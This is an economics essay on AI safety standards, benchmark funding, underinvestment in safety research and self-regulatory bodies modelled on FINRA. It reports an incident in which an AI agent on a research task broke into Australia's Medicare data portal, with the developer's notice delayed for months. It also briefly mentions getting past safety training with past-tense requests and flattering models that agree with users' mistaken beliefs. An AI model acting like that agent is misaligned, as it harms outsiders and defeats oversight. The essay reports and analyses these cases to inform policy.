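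Labels can be uninformative, though, if sellers choose the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, a theoretical paper in the *American Economic Review*, finds that simple pass-or-fail tests are then likely to dominate the market. Buyers learn that a product passed but not how well it did. According to the paper, a public authority could make such certificates more informative, and reduce wasteful spending on tests, by raising the pass mark. Sellers may therefore prefer too low a pass mark for a voluntary certificate, whereas Leland expected them to prefer too high a standard for a compulsory licence.

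### Harm to outsiders

Informing buyers better doesn't solve the problem when the people at risk aren't buyers. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), it reached public and non-public files, and OpenAI did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September.

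Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the files contained aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been affected.

This is a clear externality, because Services Australia had not hired the agent and could not take its business elsewhere. It could make its own portal more secure, and presumably should. But defending every organisation's website against every developer's agents may cost far more in total than testing the agents once.

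The delay in reporting the breach was a separate externality. Early notice would have helped Services Australia check its systems, but it would have embarrassed OpenAI and brought it little benefit. A standard could specify whom a developer must tell about a breach, and how soon. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in the Australian government as well, and a reporting rule is of limited use if the government doesn't act on the reports.

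The test-suite example shows why developers might not fix this by themselves. Suppose the consortium could add tests to its basic suite that check whether an agent breaks into other people's computers when it can't get what it needs. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Basic suite | Extended suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Value to the five developers | 20 | 25 | +5 |
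| Value to the public | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Developers' value minus cost | 10 | −5 | −15 |
| Everyone's value minus cost | 20 | 35 | +15 |

The extension costs $20 million and brings $35 million of benefits, so it is worth building. But only $5 million of those benefits go to the developers, who would lose $15 million by paying for it. They will therefore stop at the basic suite, even if none of them free rides. A consortium can prevent free riding among its members, but it can't correct this externality because the people who would benefit most are outside it.

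Swann gives three general remedies for externalities, and each would work here. A public body could build the extension itself. The government could pay the consortium a little over $15 million to build it, and the public would get $30 million of benefits. Or the law could entitle victims of break-ins to compensation, which would shift the public's losses to the developers and give them a reason to pay for the tests.

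Compensation would have done little in the Medicare case, because an agency can't sue over a breach it doesn't know about, and a court would award little for someone viewing aggregated statistics. This is one reason governments often use mandatory standards to prevent harm to outsiders. The World Bank says mandatory standards usually suit this problem, while voluntary or mandatory standards can solve coordination problems.

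Australia has moved in the same direction. Its government set up a taskforce to find out whether the breach was illegal and whether existing law was adequate. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that new rules may require AI companies to report security breaches by their products. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

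One minor breach is weak evidence for rules on that scale. The $30 million public benefit in the example is invented, and a real government would have to estimate it from rare events, most of which have done little damage so far. The main reason to act is the harm a similar agent could do to a system that holds personal records or controls equipment.

### AI benchmarks as a public good

All of these problems except lock-in appear in a recent argument about AI benchmarks, the sets of questions or tasks that people use to compare models. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that companies underinvest in good benchmarks and that governments should help pay for them. Their argument starts from the fact that benchmarks become less useful over time.

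Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. Two leading models answer the same 80 correctly and fail the same 10, so only the other 10 show which model is better. The next models may answer those 10 correctly too. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding on which models passed human performance within 18 months of its introduction.

Benchmarks stop being useful sooner when their questions leak. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers, so a model may get a high score from memory. Esposito and Zhang call this contamination and cite documented cases involving GPT-4 and Llama 2. A developer can also train a model for the style of a particular test without seeing the questions.

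Esposito and Zhang express these problems in a simple formula:

score = true quality + bias + (random error ÷ validity)

Validity here means how well the questions distinguish between the best current models. If random error typically moves a score by 2 points, halving validity doubles that error to 4 points, enough to hide a real 4-point lead. Contamination biases the scores, and running the test more often won't remove that bias.

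Keeping a benchmark useful therefore takes continual spending. In their model, a benchmark loses a share of its validity each period and regains some from new questions. If it loses 40 per cent a year and new questions add 20 points, its validity settles at 50 points. If faster progress or more leaks raise the loss to 50 per cent, the same additions keep it at only 40 points. New questions also become more expensive to write as models improve, because fewer people know enough to write them.

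Esposito and Zhang use pay data as evidence that these people are scarce. The data cover more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. On average, they earned 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. After accounting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

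Private benchmark makers must bear these costs, but much of the benefit goes to researchers, regulators and customers who pay nothing. A new set of questions might cost $100,000 to write and be worth $300,000 in total. If its maker can collect only a quarter of that value, it would get $75,000, so it won't write the questions. Esposito and Zhang conclude that private investment will be too low.

That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that makers capture only part of the value. The size of the funding shortfall depends on how much they capture, which Esposito and Zhang don't measure and list as a question for future research. If makers capture 95 per cent, the shortfall may be trivial. The pay data show that difficult evaluation work is expensive, but they don't establish a large shortfall, because high pay is also how a market attracts more experts. micro1, which supplies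 those experts, would benefit if governments paid for more of their work.

Hard questions may not need elite human authors either. For some hard tasks, a computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so no expert has to write an answer key. AI models may also be able to draft questions for one another. Either would slow the rise in costs, although people would still have to decide what is worth testing.

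The argument that a benchmark is a public good relies on nobody being able to keep others from using it. That is in some tension with the recommendation to keep the current questions secret to prevent leaks, because whoever holds secret questions can charge developers to take the test. A private testing company might cover its costs that way without public money.

But such a company would depend on the developers it grades, and here Esposito and Zhang's argument is more convincing. When a high score brings customers or regulatory approval, a developer has a reason to influence the test. Influencing the choice of subjects may be enough, without falsifying anything. A developer whose model is good at coding and bad at refusing dangerous requests will prefer a benchmark that includes a lot of coding. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect too many flattering benchmarks and too few independent ones.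 They also point out that many organisations build private tests that duplicate one another, but don't estimate the waste.

One proposal is for publicly funded institutes that are independent of AI developers. Each institute would keep its test questions secret but publish everything else, including who wrote them, how it checked for leaks and when it last replaced them. NIST's evaluation programme of July 2026, which grades models on exclusive data, already uses part of this design.

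Some benchmarks need public money more than others. A company that sells trustworthy coding scores might make money, for the same reason that MLPerf succeeded. The case for public funding is stronger for tests of whether an agent might break into a stranger's health portal, though Esposito and Zhang's evidence can't show how much to spend.

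## Why might companies do too little AI safety research?

A test for AI agents that break into other people's computers can't become a standard until someone works out how to make it accurate. Committees can agree on a unit, a procedure or a pass mark, but they mostly write down what engineers already know. For many of the dangers people want AI standards to cover, that knowledge doesn't exist yet and has to come from AI safety research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to detect and measure the dangers they pose.

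### Why missing research holds back standards

Many mature industries have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. A standard for lift cables, for example, can require a cable to hold several times the heaviest load, because engineers know when steel snaps. Nobody can yet write an equivalent rule for an AI model. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, which makes it harder to design safety testing standards and to decide who is liable for an accident.

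Many existing tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to, because a model can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Good scores also don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. Other researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

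If a committee wrote a faulty test into a standard, a dangerous model could pass it, and its developer could show the certificate to customers and courts. The committee could specify procedures instead, as the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 does, but even a company with excellent procedures needs a test that works. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", since early action may entrench measures that don't work while delay leaves people exposed to harm. Research would make the choice easier, but it needs funding.

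### Why research is hard to sell

Two economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave the standard explanation of why companies do too little research. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow wrote a more general account three years later.

Nelson began by observing that basic research often turns out to be useful for something nobody had in mind. For example, Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some birds a weak strain. They fell ill and recovered. He later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy, and he redirected his research to find out why. A company can profit from such a surprise only if it sells something that uses it, so Nelson expected companies with a wide range of products to do more basic research than specialised ones.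 He also thought that a long wait for results would deter companies worried about surviving the next few years.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Suppose a small laboratory finds a way to keep AI agents within their permissions and offers it to a developer for $5 million. The developer will want to know how it works before paying. If the laboratory explains, the developer may be able to copy the method, and if it refuses, the developer has to guess what the method is worth.

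Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, an inventor runs tests and discovers that a metal resists heat. A patent might let the inventor charge people who use the metal, but a second inventor who reads the result and tests related metals also benefits. Charging that person, and everyone who gains from the later discoveries, would take an impossibly complicated law. Economists call the value that research gives to people who didn't pay for it a spillover. Much of the value of safety research is a spillover, because a finding about why one model misbehaves is mainly useful for designing the next experiment.

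Stronger patents could also slow research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that he had been wrong to assume basic scientific findings could not be patented, but he still thought patenting them was a bad idea. Some patent holders had used their rights to keep competing researchers out of a field.

Risk is a separate obstacle. Research results are uncertain, and a company may turn down a project that is worthwhile on average because it can't afford the likely failure. People normally insure against such risks, but as Arrow pointed out, a company that would get its money back if its research failed would have much less reason to make the research succeed, and an insurer would struggle to distinguish bad luck from lack of effort. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow considered this an imperfect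 solution.

A company can avoid most spillovers by keeping its results secret. That restores its incentive to do the research but wastes knowledge that others could use at almost no extra cost. Arrow thought this waste was unavoidable as long as research had to pay for itself, because the more successfully a company captures the value of an invention, the fewer people use it.

Arrow therefore expected private companies to spend too little on research, especially basic research. He concluded that governments or other bodies that don't seek a profit would have to pay for some of it, but admitted that it would be hard to work out how much.

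### A project that nobody will pay for

Suppose a $100 million research project has a one-in-ten chance of finding a training method that stops AI agents from breaking into other people's computers. Success would be worth $150 million to each of five developers and would prevent $2 billion of harm to outsiders. The table shows each benefit multiplied by the one-in-ten chance of success, in millions of dollars.

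| Whose benefits count | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 150 | 15 | −85 |
| All five developers | 750 | 75 | −25 |
| Everyone | 2,750 | 275 | +175 |

The project is clearly worth doing, but no developer will pay for it alone, and neither will a consortium of all five. Even a merger of all five wouldn't help, because most of the benefit goes to outsiders, as it did with the extended test suite.

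Now suppose that one developer could keep the method secret and earn $1.2 billion by using it to win customers from its rivals. Its expected return would be $120 million, so it would pay for the research. But it would not share the result, because its profit depends on having the only safe agents. Even if it won half the market, the other half would be using unprotected agents, and about $1 billion of avoidable harm would still happen.

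In this example, a small laboratory might hesitate even if someone promised it the full $2.75 billion for a success, because with $200 million to spend it could try only two such projects and would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one success. A funder that could afford ten independent projects would have a 65 per cent chance.

The figure of one in ten is the least realistic part of the example. Nelson came to think that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly. In many cases, nobody had imagined the path that research took, so nobody could have assigned it a probability. A research manager at an AI company can't look up the odds that a new approach to controlling agents will work. This makes the project harder to justify to investors, but it also makes it harder to calculate whether public funding is justified.

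### How large are the spillovers?

Economists have tried to measure the spillovers from ordinary company research. The main difficulty is that a rival may learn from a company's research but may also lose customers to the better product that results. If the lost business outweighed the learning, companies might be doing too much research, each spending heavily to take customers from the others.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how much American companies overlapped in the fields where they patented and, separately, in the industries where they sold. A camera maker and a maker of medical scanners, for example, might both patent image sensors but sell to different customers. If the camera maker's productivity rises after the scanner maker does more research, the camera maker probably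 learned something from that research.

Rising demand might also lead companies in the same field to increase their research at the same time, which would look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues dealt with this by using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to demand. They found that the gains to other companies were much larger than the losses, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it.

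Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies instead of 705 and with data up to 2015. They estimated a private return of 13.6 per cent and a social return of 57.7 per cent, compared with 20.7 and 55.0 per cent in the original study. The new figures come from two short calculations:

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 per cent

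social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 per cent

The first number, 2.345, is the typical company's output divided by its accumulated research spending. The 0.015 measures how much a company's own research raises its output, and the 0.231 measures how much that research raises the output of companies with similar technology. The 0.043 is business taken from rivals, which is a gain to the company but not to society. That business accounts for about 10 of the 13.6 percentage points, so the typical company's research pays mainly by winning customers from competitors.

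The calculation is rough because Lucking and colleagues assumed that all companies have the same sales, research stocks and links to one another, and their data cover listed American companies from before the current AI industry existed. Still, they found that both returns had stayed broadly stable for 30 years, which suggests that the gap between them isn't specific to one technology. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller companies produce smaller spillovers because they tend to work in technical niches. The leading AI developers, by contrast, all build similar models with similar methods.

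These estimates measure what companies produce and leave out harm to the public, so they would miss the $2 billion in the example. They also cover research of every kind. Work that makes models more capable has spillovers too, and a tax credit for all AI research would subsidize it along with safety work. The case for supporting safety research in particular depends on showing that developers capture less of its value than they do of other AI research.

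### Safety research that sells

Developers already fund a great deal of safety research because reliable models sell. A law firm, for example, won't pay for an assistant that invents court cases. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that safety work is often hard to separate from improving the product, so fierce competition should produce a lot of it. Trout's example is hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. A company that solved it would have a large advantage over its competitors.

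Training from human feedback shows that safety research can be profitable enough for companies to pursue without government payment. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers worked on the method partly to make AI systems do what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula. It also helped turn programs that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. Trout notes that companies have refined the method extensively and still rely on it.

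How far this goes depends on who is hurt when the research hasn't been done.

| Aim of the research | Who is hurt without it | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer invented facts and coding errors | Mostly customers | More sales |
| Agents that stay within their permissions | Customers and outsiders | Sales to cautious businesses |
| Refusing to help with crimes | Mostly outsiders | A better reputation, but some annoyed customers |
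| Tests for dangerous abilities | Mostly outsiders | Early warning, but perhaps a delayed release |
| Preventing rare catastrophic failures | Almost anyone | Little that shows up in sales |

Market incentives are strongest for reliability. Customers run into errors every day and can compare products, so a developer can recover much of what it spends on reliability. Incentives to keep agents within their permissions are mixed. A company that uses an agent wants it to stay out of the payroll files, but may never find out that it accessed someone else's computer.

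Companies have less incentive to prevent catastrophic failures. A developer can work for years on preventing an accident that might never have happened, and have no difference to show customers. It also can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, other people would bear nine-tenths of the loss even if every victim won in court. Trout expects companies to neglect this work for similar reasons. Some researchers think preventing such failures will require entirely new ways of building AI, possibly with mathematical guarantees of safety. Developing these would take long exploratory research of the kind Nelson and Arrow expected companies to avoid.

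The same line of research can also fall at different points on this scale. Making a model more pleasant to talk to is good for sales, but in the experiment with warmer models it also made dangerous errors more common. Feedback from satisfied customers wouldn't have revealed the problem, because in some of the errors the model agreed with users' mistaken beliefs.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that companies will do little or no safety research, but it is much less convincing for research that protects people other than customers. *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (Tassey, 2005) distinguishes between spending too little on research overall and spending on the wrong mix of research. This distinction fits the AI industry well, since a developer with a very large safety budget could still neglect the few projects that matter most to the public.

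### What developers spend

Safety budgets are hard to compare because safety overlaps with product quality. Two developers doing the same work could report very different budgets if one counted all its work on hallucinations and the other counted only its research on catastrophic failures. Developers also know more than outsiders about which safety problems came up during training and how a model did on internal tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, much of this information remains undisclosed.

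*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that, according to one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes work on making models more capable, so it doesn't measure safety spending, but it shows that the developer had a lot of computing power to allocate as it chose.

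The paper uses a mathematical model to compare two ways a developer could free up computing power for extra safety research, by serving its customers less or by slowing its work on capabilities. With accounts like these, slowing capability work comes out better in the model, partly because customers are already short of capacity. The paper also recommends making most of the cuts early in a period of rapid AI progress. One model isn't strong evidence about the right amount, but it makes the trade-off clear. More safety research may mainly displace capability research that could have used the same chips.

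Companies' staffing and testing decisions provide more evidence, though it is ambiguous. Trout cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, and press reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous abilities or finished them only after release. These reports suggest that commercial deadlines sometimes take priority over safety work. They don't show how much total research the companies did, since a company can close one team and move its members to others.

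Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI systems, about as many respondents wanted more, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. Respondents may instead have thought that bias was less important, regardless of how much companies were spending on it.

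Companies now publish more about how they plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated these plans, called frontier safety frameworks, in 2025. The frameworks help outsiders know what to expect, but planning to run a test is different from researching whether it works.

Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and argues for making developers buy it, so a finding that developers neglect catastrophic risks suits that business. The incentive argument doesn't depend on Trout's evidence, but the evidence from 2024 to 2026 leaves the size of the shortfall uncertain.

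### How competition affects safety research

Competition encourages the safety research that customers will pay for and discourages much of the rest. Suppose a safety study would cost $20 million and delay a new model by two months. If a rival releases its own model in that time, the developer loses $200 million in sales, so the study costs $220 million in total, of which only $20 million appears in the research budget. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor.

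This favours quick projects over slow ones. A team can often improve a model's refusals before the next release, but may need years to find out whether a completely different design would be easier to control. Many AI companies are also start-ups that lose money and depend on new investment. Trout argues that their owners may worry more about falling behind in the next year than about a rare accident, since falling behind could put the company out of business just as surely.

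Less competition wouldn't necessarily lead to more safety research. Arrow found that an established monopoly had less to gain from an invention than a competitive industry did. Suppose a monopoly earns $50 million a year and a new product would raise that to $80 million. The monopoly would gain $30 million a year, while a newcomer that took over the market with the same product would gain the full $80 million. Arrow assumed that inventors could charge everyone who used their inventions. That assumption fits reliability, since a more reliable product brings in customers, but it doesn't fit a safety method that mainly protects people who aren't customers.

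Rival developers do share an interest in their industry's reputation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the public and regulators turned against each country's whole nuclear industry. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. An AI developer could also suffer from a competitor's accident, so it has a reason to share safety methods it has already developed. Sharing them may cost it little if customers wouldn't have paid extra for them.

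But an industry's reputation is itself a public good, so each developer can free ride on the others' care. Concern for that shared reputation is therefore more likely to lead companies to publish results they already have than to pay for a $100 million project that will probably fail.

### What computing costs do to outside researchers

Universities and non-profits could do the research that companies neglect, because they don't need to sell anything and academics are rewarded for publishing. Arrow thought that when research is at an early stage, researchers should try many approaches and share their results freely, because nobody can yet tell which approach is best. But many experiments on advanced AI need more computing power than a university can afford.

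The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues report that these costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. At that rate, a budget large enough to train a leading model would cover only about a twelfth of the cost two years later.

Some safety research doesn't require training a model from scratch. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, and Bengio and colleagues say that better open-weight models may let more researchers examine highly capable systems. An academic can examine such a model's internals, or try to break its safeguards, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

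Other questions are much harder to study from outside. Removing information about biological weapons from the training data, so the model never learns it, is a promising idea. Researchers have found that such filtering can work, but testing it on a model as large as the leading ones would require training another model of that size. Developers also use internal models that are more capable than any available to the public. If a new danger first appears in one of these, nobody outside the company can study it without the company's permission.

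The same companies also hire many of the people who could do independent research. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association, reports that 71 per cent of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41 per cent in 2011. It argues that large technology companies have little reason to give computing resources to potential competitors, and that markets are unlikely to fund ideas without a direct financial return. It recommends more federal money for research and shared computing. The association represents people who would receive that money, so it is hardly neutral, but the job figures don't depend on its recommendations.

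A researcher who moves from a university to an AI developer can still benefit society, and may do better safety research there with more computing power and the newest models. Company laboratories have made basic discoveries before. Nelson gives the example of William Shockley and his team at Bell Laboratories, who built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Explaining why led to theoretical work that won a Nobel Prize. AI developers are likely to make some safety discoveries in the same way, by encountering strange behaviour before anyone else does.

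The move does change who chooses the research questions and who sees the results. A company can decline to study a problem that might delay its product, or keep the findings to itself. Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research is generally better done in universities and public laboratories, because they are more inclined to make their findings fully public. Having fewer independent groups also reduces the variety of approaches. Taufer and colleagues add that society might not notice the loss, because nobody can point to a discovery that was never made.

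Companies can also lose when too little open research is done. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on government support for computing research in the United States, emphasises that open, exploratory research complements companies' own work and helps to guide it. One example is reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Training from human feedback, the most commercially successful safety research, grew partly out of it. Andrew Barto, who shared computing's Turing Award in 2025 for foundational work on reinforcement learning, relied on government grants decades before the method became commercially important.

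### Whether AI can make safety research cheaper

AI systems can now do some of the research themselves, which may change these calculations. In the example of the $100 million project, a consortium expects $75 million from the research and a single developer expects $15 million. If AI cut the cost by more than 25 per cent without changing the chance of success, the consortium would gain by funding the project. A single developer would gain only if the cost fell by more than 85 per cent.

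Cheaper labour wouldn't reduce every cost equally. An AI system can write the code for an experiment, but the experiment may still need thousands of chips. Someone also has to check the result, and a mistaken finding that a dangerous model is safe could be worse than no finding. It would be particularly unwise to rely on AI systems to check research on whether those same systems deceive people.

AI also makes capability research cheaper, and capability research competes with safety research for the same computing power. Suppose a safety project now costs $10 million and has an expected value of $15 million to the developer, which makes it profitable. A capability project with the same cost may have an expected value of $40 million. A developer with $100 million of computing power and ten such capability projects will fund all ten and have nothing left for the safety project.

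Companies may also delay safety research if they expect it to become more productive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* presents a model in which doing the research early is generally better when the computing power for it would otherwise serve customers, but not necessarily if the research is quickly becoming more productive. A developer might therefore reasonably wait a year for better AI researchers. In the meantime, it may release the model that the research was meant to make safe, and any standards committee that needs the results will also have to wait.

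## Can the leading AI companies set safety standards for themselves?

Suppose researchers find a reliable test for dangerous AI agents, and the leading developers agree to run it before every release. That agreement would be harder to keep than one about file formats, because a developer could release sooner by skipping the test, and its customers might never notice.

### Why companies break agreements they want

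In a hypothetical example, two developers each have a new model ready, and each can either test it for 30 days or release it at once. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with Developer 1's first.

| | Developer 2 tests | Developer 2 releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer 1 releases at once** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each developer earns more if both test than if neither does, perhaps because an accident would put customers off the whole industry. But whatever the other does, each earns $1 billion more by releasing at once than by testing. It earns $4 billion instead of $3 billion if the other tests, and $2 billion instead of $1 billion if the other releases at once. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both release at once and earn $2 billion each, although each would earn $3 billion if both tested.

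A fine can change the result, but only if the offender risks getting caught. If p is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine in billions of dollars, testing pays when p × F is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all early releases, the fine must be more than $2 billion. If they catch a tenth, it must be more than $10 billion, and if nobody checks, no fine is large enough.

Developers that expect to release many models can also punish each other for skipping tests. Suppose two developers both test their models, but each will stop testing for good if it finds out that the other has skipped tests to release early. Releasing early brings in an extra $1 billion now but, if discovered, costs the developer $1 billion in every later round of releases. If every breach is discovered, a developer will keep testing as long as it values a dollar in the next round at 50 cents or more today.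 If only a quarter of breaches are discovered, it must value that dollar at 80 cents or more. An AI developer might not be that patient if it thinks the next model or two will decide who wins the market.

Companies that stay outside the agreement can also undermine it. If a third developer releases without testing, the two that test lose sales to it, and they can escape the fine by leaving the agreement. An enforcement body therefore needs either a benefit it can withhold from outsiders or a law that requires every developer to join.

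The game also assumes that the developers want everyone to test. If accidents mainly hurt strangers, each developer might make only $1.8 billion when both test, less than the $2 billion each makes when neither does. They would then have no reason to make the agreement. A self-regulatory body, which an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members, can help companies keep to a standard they all want, but it is much less likely to impose one stricter than they want.

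Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and share good practice. The Forum can help developers decide how to use a 30-day testing period, but it cannot fine a company that stops testing after three days.

### The voluntary order of June 2026

The US government could supply the missing penalty, but President Trump's first attempt in 2026 did not include one. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency would use these measurements to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers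 to give the government access to those models.

The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to "other trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. A developer that gave the government two days would still be within the limit. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens could fall outside it. The order also rules out using this part of it to create a compulsory licence.

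The original proposal would have given the government a longer period of 90 days, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive.

Developers could ignore the framework without breaking any rule, but they had other reasons to cooperate. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI wanted to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public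 in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

These interventions were real but unpredictable penalties. A fine for skipping a known test gives a developer a reason to run the test, while a sudden freeze mainly encourages it to stay on good terms with officials.

### What Amodei and Hassabis proposed

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans for outside testing that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published by mid-July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The AI agency could block the release of models from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. His proposed US-led forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models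 and markets to make them comply.

Amodei's plan solves the two-developer game because neither developer could release early. But it depends on the agency having good tests, which don't yet exist for many AI dangers. An agency that could veto releases but had weak tests might block harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of where it was made or whether the public could download it. Developers would at first share these models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber and biological dangers, working with federal agencies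 and national laboratories where national security was involved. It would also look for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests, perhaps every three months at first, and would eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of the board's members to be independent and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

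Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. This matters because a developer that benefits from the voluntary stage can always try to prolong it by asking for another improvement to the tests. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but called for a precise plan for ending it. He also asked for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

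Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal, and Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes anything like licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing.

### How FINRA works

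Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by members' fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who sell securities, and settles disputes.

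FINRA's power comes from federal law. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers' associations to regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law now requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to such an association, and FINRA is the only one. A brokerage that dislikes FINRA's rules therefore can't resign and keep trading, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary body and stay in business.

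The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can alter FINRA's rules. A firm can appeal a FINRA fine or suspension to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body with the power to keep models off the market would probably face similar lawsuits, so it would need a public agency to oversee it.

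Even with this legal support, critics doubt that FINRA is strict enough. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules properly. The two-developer game predicts this behavior when p × F is too small. A $10 million fine would not deter a developer that could make an extra $1 billion by breaking the rules.

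Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting's analysis of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA gave no firm that label in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to see misconduct, and the lack of labels could partly reflect a new programme's slow start. Bennett ran the enforcement, so that criticism is harder to dismiss.

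An AI version of FINRA would also depend on far fewer companies for its funding. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can survive the loss of almost any one of them. If six AI developers shared the costs of a new body equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget. An inspector might hesitate to fail a model from a company that pays for a sixth of the staff. A compulsory levy would help, since a company couldn't stop paying after a bad result.

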